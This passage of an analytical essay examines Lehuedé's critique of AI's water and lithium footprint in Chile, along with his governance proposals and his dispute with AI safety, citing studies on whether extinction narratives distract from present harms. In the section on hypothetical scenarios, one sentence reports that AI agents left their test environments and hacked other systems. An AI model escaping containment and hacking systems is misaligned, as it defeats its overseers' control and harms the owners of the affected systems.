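This liquid, however, is mainly undrinkable brine, which companies leave to evaporate in shallow ponds for a year or two, so it would be meaningless to convert these volumes into the number of households they could supply. The pumping can still do harm. Besides the decline of flamingos and algarrobo trees, Lehuedé cites research on a loss of microbial diversity. It is harder to establish how much of the damage comes from brine pumping, how much from other users of water and how much from drought. According to Lehuedé, an environmental court in the north acknowledged "scientific uncertainty" in 2019 about how much water was available. The volume of brine is a reason to study the salt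 flat closely, but it is not enough to establish how much harm the pumping does.

AI's share of that harm is smaller still. Lehuedé gives no figure for AI, but he says that electric vehicles drive most of the demand for lithium, so all other uses together account for less than half. Phones and smart speakers are only some of those uses, and people would buy phones without AI. If AI disappeared, pumping in the Atacama would probably continue at much the same rate.

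### How much water data centres use now

Google's other Santiago data centre, in Quilicura, used 461 million litres of water in 2024, or about 1.26 million a day, according to a Google figure cited in GDA's *¿Qué tanta agua usan los data centers hoy en Chile?*, an *El Mercurio* article from September 2026. That would supply the homes of roughly 8,000 people in Cerrillos. Its daily use is far below the three to five million gallons (11 to 19 million litres) that a Texas water expert described to EcoAméricas as typical of a data centre.

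| | Million litres a day | Kind of water |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2019 Cerrillos design, maximum | 14.6 | Fresh groundwater |
| The same design, estimated normal use | 3.8 | Fresh groundwater |
| All Cerrillos households, 2019 | 14.0 | Drinking water |
| Google's Quilicura centre, actual use in 2024 | 1.26 | Water for cooling |
| Atacama, at 2,000 litres per second | 173 | Mainly brine |
| Atacama, at 4,100 litres per second | 354 | Brine, possibly with fresh water |

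Chile's data centre association told *El Mercurio* that no centre built in the past five years consumes water continuously, because the newer ones recirculate it or cool with gas. Microsoft said that it uses no water for cooling in Chile. Both claims come from the industry, but the environmental group FIMA sees the same trend in the projects under assessment and credits the communities that raised the alarm. If FIMA is right, the protests changed the industry, a better result than Lehuedé could report in his article, which was finished before the court ruling. His description of data centres as water-intensive would then fit Chile's older centres better than its new ones. The exemption from assessment will make the trend harder to follow, because assessment files can reveal a project's water use, and MOSACAT found the 169-litre figure in one.

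The most quoted worldwide figure is a projection. Lehuedé's article cites an estimate that AI may account for 4.1 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water use in 2027, half the United Kingdom's. Hao used the same research. Masley points out that this figure measures water withdrawn, and that power stations take most of it from rivers or lakes and put it back. The same study estimated that 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres would evaporate, about a tenth as much. Hao has since changed "consume" to "use" in her book. Lehuedé's article already said "use", but it doesn't give the smaller number.

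Electricity is a bigger burden. Pablo Haya Coll, a researcher at the Autonomous University of Madrid, highlighted a June 2026 report's finding that data centres would rank eleventh in the world for electricity consumption if they were a country. AI accounted for around 20 percent of data centres' consumption in 2025, and the report projects 40 percent for 2030. About 90 percent of specialised AI capacity is in the United States and China, which makes it difficult to present AI data centres as mainly a burden that rich countries place on poor ones, though this point does not apply to mining.

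### Local scarcity and Bill Gates

Lehuedé argues that reassuring totals hide scarcity in particular places. The Cerrillos judgment is good evidence for this. A few million litres a day would be trivial in a wet region, but the court was dealing with an aquifer whose users already held rights to more water than it could sustain, after more than a decade of drought. National averages would not have shown any of this. But anyone making this argument needs to get the local figures right, and those on the poster and the slide were wrong.

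Microsoft's founder Bill Gates said "Let's not go overboard" about AI's use of resources, arguing that AI would save more energy through efficiency than it consumed. In 2024, Lehuedé responded in EcoAméricas that this was the "type of utilitarian logic that took us to the climate crisis", and that it seemed to treat environmental damage as a mere externality, a harm that falls on outsiders.

Gates and Lehuedé were partly talking about different things. Gates made a prediction about energy, and calling it utilitarian doesn't show that it is false. A better reply is that companies can grow faster than their efficiency improves. EcoAméricas argues this about computer chips, saying that rising production outweighs the savings. Lehuedé's position is stronger on water, because an efficient factory in Germany does not refill an aquifer in Santiago. Carbon emissions do the same damage wherever they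 occur, so cuts elsewhere can offset them.

### What air cooling changes

Air cooling removes the demand for water that first brought MOSACAT together. When Google dropped the wells from its plan, the municipality and thirteen of the fourteen residents in the lawsuit withdrew. The municipality, at least, seems to have been satisfied once Google agreed to leave the water in the ground. That fits a dispute over a scarce resource better than a disagreement about what water is.

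Air cooling may have moved some of the water problem elsewhere, because it needs more electricity. Andrés Díaz, an engineer at Diego Portales University, told *El Mercurio* that operators don't count the water used to generate that electricity. The amount depends on the power source, and Chile has plenty of sun for solar power. Multiplying the substation's 120 megawatts by the hours in a year would not give actual electricity consumption, and would repeat the mistake people made with the 169 litres. In 2024, experts told EcoAméricas that air-based systems could not yet handle heavy processing without some water. If that is still true, a centre full of AI hardware might need water later, although Google's current plan includes none for cooling.

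An ethics based on the elements can also cover heat, noise and exhaust, since air is an element. Lehuedé asked in the UNCTAD slides, "Water is concrete but what about other environmental impacts?" But his evidence is about water, and MOSACAT chose water because neighbours could easily imagine losing it. A heat island is harder to picture, and the risk from diesel depends on a spill or a power cut. The new design would also store less diesel than the old one, so Google can say it has improved the project in this respect.

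In a public letter quoted by Parra, MOSACAT objected that the October decision took away residents' chance to comment, demand answers and have a voice in the discussion. This is a complaint about *autonomía*, and it would be just as strong if the new data centre needed neither water nor diesel.

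## His proposals for AI governance and his dispute with AI safety

Most of Lehuedé's policy proposals would help people like the Cerrillos residents, who had no chance to comment on Google's new project. He has made them mainly in interviews and talks, so they contain little detail.

### What he asks for

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft publish figures on their electricity and water use, but Lehuedé told AlgorithmWatch that most of the time nobody checks them. He wants third parties to check them, ideally worldwide. He also complained to Disconnect that the companies break down greenhouse gas emissions by region but not water use. Regional reporting of water use is his most practical proposal, because water shortages are local and Google has published a figure for Quilicura, which shows that a company can report on a single site.

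He also wants communities to have technical help before they negotiate. MOSACAT's members did not know at first how much 169 litres per second was, and they found little support when they looked for engineers to explain it. His UNCTAD slides, *Data Centre Activism in Chile & Beyond*, propose that technology companies pay for support before, during and after a project. The slides also suggest an ombudsperson, an independent official who takes up complaints, but put a question mark after the idea. Google's opponents might not trust an official paid by Google. A compulsory levy would help, but in Chile the state collecting it would also support the project.

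Lehuedé thinks transparency rules don't go far enough. "What about incorporating these communities in the very governance of data centers?" he asked Disconnect. He would also like people from different parts of the world to discuss together where data centres should go. He does not say whether a community could refuse one. If it could not, taking part in governance would fall well short of *autonomía*, because the company would already have set the aim. But a right to refuse could let each town push the data centre on to the next, which he says often happens when activists stop a project.

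In his slides, Lehuedé recommends that regulators develop criteria for siting data centres, and adds "degrowth" in brackets. Degrowth is the idea that rich societies should deliberately produce and consume less to stay within ecological limits, while protecting people's wellbeing. Lehuedé does not spell out the criteria, but presumably planners would ask whether a service justifies its water and electricity use before deciding where to put the servers. That would go much further than moving data centres to cooler or wetter places, which allows the total to keep growing.

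### Moratoria

In October 2024 Lehuedé said that moratoria were not the answer, Desmarais reports in *Do we want fewer emissions or more Netflix?* He wanted companies to include local perspectives from the start and communities to have access to knowledge. Two activists in the same article, Jerry Mac Evilly of Friends of the Earth in Ireland and Aurora Gómez Delgado in Spain, disagreed. They wanted their countries to stop building data centres until there was a robust plan for them. Mac Evilly's plan would limit energy consumption and make operators invest in on-site renewable power.

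Lehuedé's position is hard to reconcile with his interest in degrowth, or with his complaint that companies are building "in a rush". A pause would give regulators time to write the criteria he wants. Rogers, Levin and Eubanks defend moratoria for roughly this reason in *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (2026), although Eubanks runs a fund that pays for such campaigns.

Their two main European cases turned out differently. The Dutch government paused very large data centres after residents of Zeewolde fought a Meta project, and later restricted those above 70 megawatts to two sites. In Ireland the grid operator stopped connecting data centres around Dublin in 2021 because it feared blackouts. That pause lapsed in December 2025. Data centres used 23 percent of the country's electricity that year, up from five percent a decade earlier.

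A pause does little unless a government uses it to make lasting rules. That is a reason to combine moratoria with Lehuedé's proposals, not to reject moratoria. Events in Chile since his remark also support the activists' position, because Google came back under looser rules and residents had no formal say.

### The European Union and the United Nations

In an interview with AlgorithmWatch while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Lehuedé attributed the draft's neglect of environmental harm to "Western Europe's historical hypocrisy". He said Europe defends democracy at home but worries less about human rights elsewhere, so it is no surprise that its laws ignore damage outside Europe. This may explain the neglect of lithium, but not of data centres, which also cause problems within Europe, as in the example he had just given of Ireland's electricity.

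The EU has since dealt with part of his complaint. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document their energy consumption, but has no equivalent rule for water. A separate 2024 regulation makes data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report both energy and water use every year, but the EU publishes only aggregate figures, so residents cannot look up the figures for a data centre near them. Neither rule covers the water that lithium companies use in Chile.

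Lehuedé called UN agencies "quite biased" for promoting AI as a solution to the climate crisis while overlooking its emissions. In a 2022 LSE blog post, he cited the UN's claim that "AI is saving the world" as an example. The criticism is too broad to apply to the whole UN. UNCTAD gave him a platform, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026), a UN document, has a section on environmental implications.

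### The case against the "AI extinction" agenda

Lehuedé's other dispute is with AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. His article on elemental ethics contains an argument that one can set out like this:

1. Warnings that AI could cause human extinction rest on hypothetical scenarios.
2. A narrow and well-funded group promotes them.
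3. They draw attention away from communities whose survival is already under threat.
4. Therefore, the debate about extinction is leaving out people it ought to include.

Lehuedé's main example is a speech by the Council's former leader at the 2019 UN climate conference. The leader said that people were losing their water to lithium operations for the sake of electronic devices "that we all enjoy nowadays", and that mining had brought his people close to extinction. Lehuedé says that AI experts began using the word "extinction" only after this speech. This is wrong, since he himself cites *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on how AI could end the human species.

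In the speech, the Council's leader was talking about the end of one people, the Lickan Antay, while Bostrom was writing about the end of humanity. Lehuedé sees a form of "necropolitics" in a debate that concentrates on human extinction and ignores the threat to the Lickan Antay. He takes the term from the philosopher Achille Mbembe, and here it means deciding whose lives deserve protection. But human extinction would kill the Lickan Antay too, so working to prevent it does not in itself treat their lives as worth less. Lehuedé has a better case when he questions who gets money and attention now.

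None of this makes him an opponent of AI as such, because he says his ethics takes no yes-or-no position on developing it.

### How hypothetical are the scenarios?

In 2024 Lehuedé listed bioterrorism, automated warfare and rogue robots among hypothetical scenarios. Automated warfare was an odd choice, because in the same article he mentions automated weapons as an existing use of AI. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. AI acting outside its developers' control is therefore no longer hypothetical, although human extinction is still a hypothetical scenario.

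The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that governments set up after a 2023 summit, says that some risks from the most capable AI are already causing documented harm while others remain uncertain (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Philosophers still dispute whether and how misbehaving software could lead to catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the argument that advanced AI would seek power over people, and says that such strong political concern needs an equally strong argument.

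Lehuedé cannot dismiss a danger just because it has not happened yet. MOSACAT campaigned against Google's data centre in Cerrillos before it was built, when the group could not be certain that anyone would lose water, and he praised the activists for acting before any environmental tipping point. AI safety researchers reason in much the same way. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Lehuedé could fairly reply that a drought and a permit application are better grounds for precaution than a thought experiment, but the dispute would then be about how strong the evidence is.

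### Is the group narrow and well funded?

Lehuedé blames lobbying by organisations with ties to the AI industry. He also blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Both ideas are popular where companies develop AI, and he thinks they have given an elite an excuse to impose its own priorities.

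Lehuedé is right that work on existential risk is well funded. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reports that one campaigning organisation, the Future of Life Institute, received more than $600 million for such work.

"Narrow" is less accurate. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Chile, nominated experts to advise on the 2026 safety report. Academics, politicians and civil society figures signed an earlier statement on extinction risk, as did technology executives. But a government nominee does not speak for the Lickan Antay, and Chile's government has often opposed the country's data centre activists. So the group is international but does not include the people Lehuedé has in mind. In any case, a warning is not false just because wealthy people issue it.

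### Does talk of extinction distract?

Many others have made the distraction argument, including the journal *Nature* in a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

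The extinction stories raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The same rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third study was not significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested. However, in the second study, readers of extinction stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed significance after correction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Regardless of what they read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

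This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about present harms. But it does not test Lehuedé's claim very closely, because the present harms that Hoes and Gilardi highlight are bias, misinformation and job losses, not water or mining. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that a focus on immediate harms can itself give an inadequate picture of harm in the global South.

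Survey respondents can also give every problem a high score, whereas foundations and parliaments have to choose between problems because their money and time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore says that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

Studies of news coverage give Lehuedé some support. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos analysed 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between 2022 and 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent of the articles, about four times as many as environmental risks, at 1.86 percent. Both got far less coverage than societal risks, such as job losses and election misinformation, which appeared in 50.6 percent. The sample included no South American countries,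 and a language model sorted the articles with only moderate accuracy.

The same researchers' six-country study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), found that "socioeconomic and environmental" risks were the most covered group. That category is too broad to show how much of the coverage concerned water. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion pieces and found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, as warnings about extinction were spreading. These preliminary findings are not what one would expect if the warnings had crowded out everything else.

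In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) test the distraction argument against examples from lawmaking. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs may exist. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute. None of the examples concerns mines or data centres.

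Lehuedé's own cases are perhaps the best evidence against his third premise. Chile approved Google's first project in February 2020, about three years before AI extinction became a major political topic. Officials argued about old water rights, and many neighbours liked the idea of having Google nearby. Hopes of investment seem to have done more than fears about AI to push the environment aside. This may be true elsewhere. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of 35 public statements and the AI strategies of twelve African countries and the African Union, describes policymakers who embrace AI as a path to economic transformation and pay less attention to long-term risks.

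### What happened to the environment in the safety reports

The clearest sign of a shift in institutional attention is a change between two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) gave "risks to the environment" their own section among the systemic risks. The 2026 edition has no such section. It concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable AI and notes in a footnote that the previous edition also addressed environmental impacts, bias, privacy and copyright.

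Bengio says the narrower focus followed extensive consultation and lets the report complement other work, including the UN panel's. That is a reasonable division of labour, and the 2026 report still covers jobs and human autonomy. But people who rely on it to learn about AI's dangers will now learn less about the environmental ones. A survey of newspaper readers cannot detect this kind of effect.

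### Could the two sides work together?

AI safety researchers usually reply that both kinds of harm deserve work. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts that one worry sometimes displaces another but says people should generally assume it does not. Swoboda and colleagues add that regulating current harms may also reduce existential risk. This is plausible for rules on testing or liability but less so for rules on water use, because an air-cooled data centre can run a dangerous model just as well as a water-cooled one.

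The two outlooks differ in more than their choice of harm:

| | Lehuedé | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Communities near mines and data centres, and their relations with water | Potentially everyone |
| When | Now, with effects on aquifers that may last a century | Partly now, with the worst harms in the future |
| What counts as evidence | Local testimony, ancestral knowledge and studies of particular places | Tests of AI models, incidents and forecasts |
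| Who should decide | Affected communities, with companies and regulators | Mainly governments and developers, with expert advice |

The disagreement in the last row is the hardest to reconcile. Lehuedé could accept every technical finding in the safety reports and still object that nobody asked the Lickan Antay what they wanted from AI. Safety researchers could answer that a town cannot decide on a risk that crosses borders. Both sides distrust companies that assess their own work. Lehuedé wants outsiders to check water reports, and Bengio and colleagues note that most of the industry's efforts to manage risk are still voluntary.

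Safety and environmental campaigners have practical reasons to cooperate. Rogers and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which the research group Social Change Lab tested eleven arguments about AI on 3,467 people. Environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, and extinction came last. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also conclude that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. MOSACAT made a similar judgement in 2019 when it campaigned on water instead of privacy. If these results hold, the environmental argument would help safety campaigners more than the extinction argument would help environmental campaigners.

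People around the data centre and AI safety movements had some contact in 2026. On 28 February hundreds of people marched to Google DeepMind's London offices in a protest organised by Pull the Plug and Pause AI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Rogers and colleagues illustrate their article on data centres with a photograph of the march, but they do not say that any residents' groups took part, and their advice to campaigners does not mention loss of control over AI. In his 2022 post Lehuedé called for data centre activists, the digital rights movement and technology workers' unions to unite against a few very rich companies. He did not mention AI safety campaigners, although some of them now protest outside the same companies.
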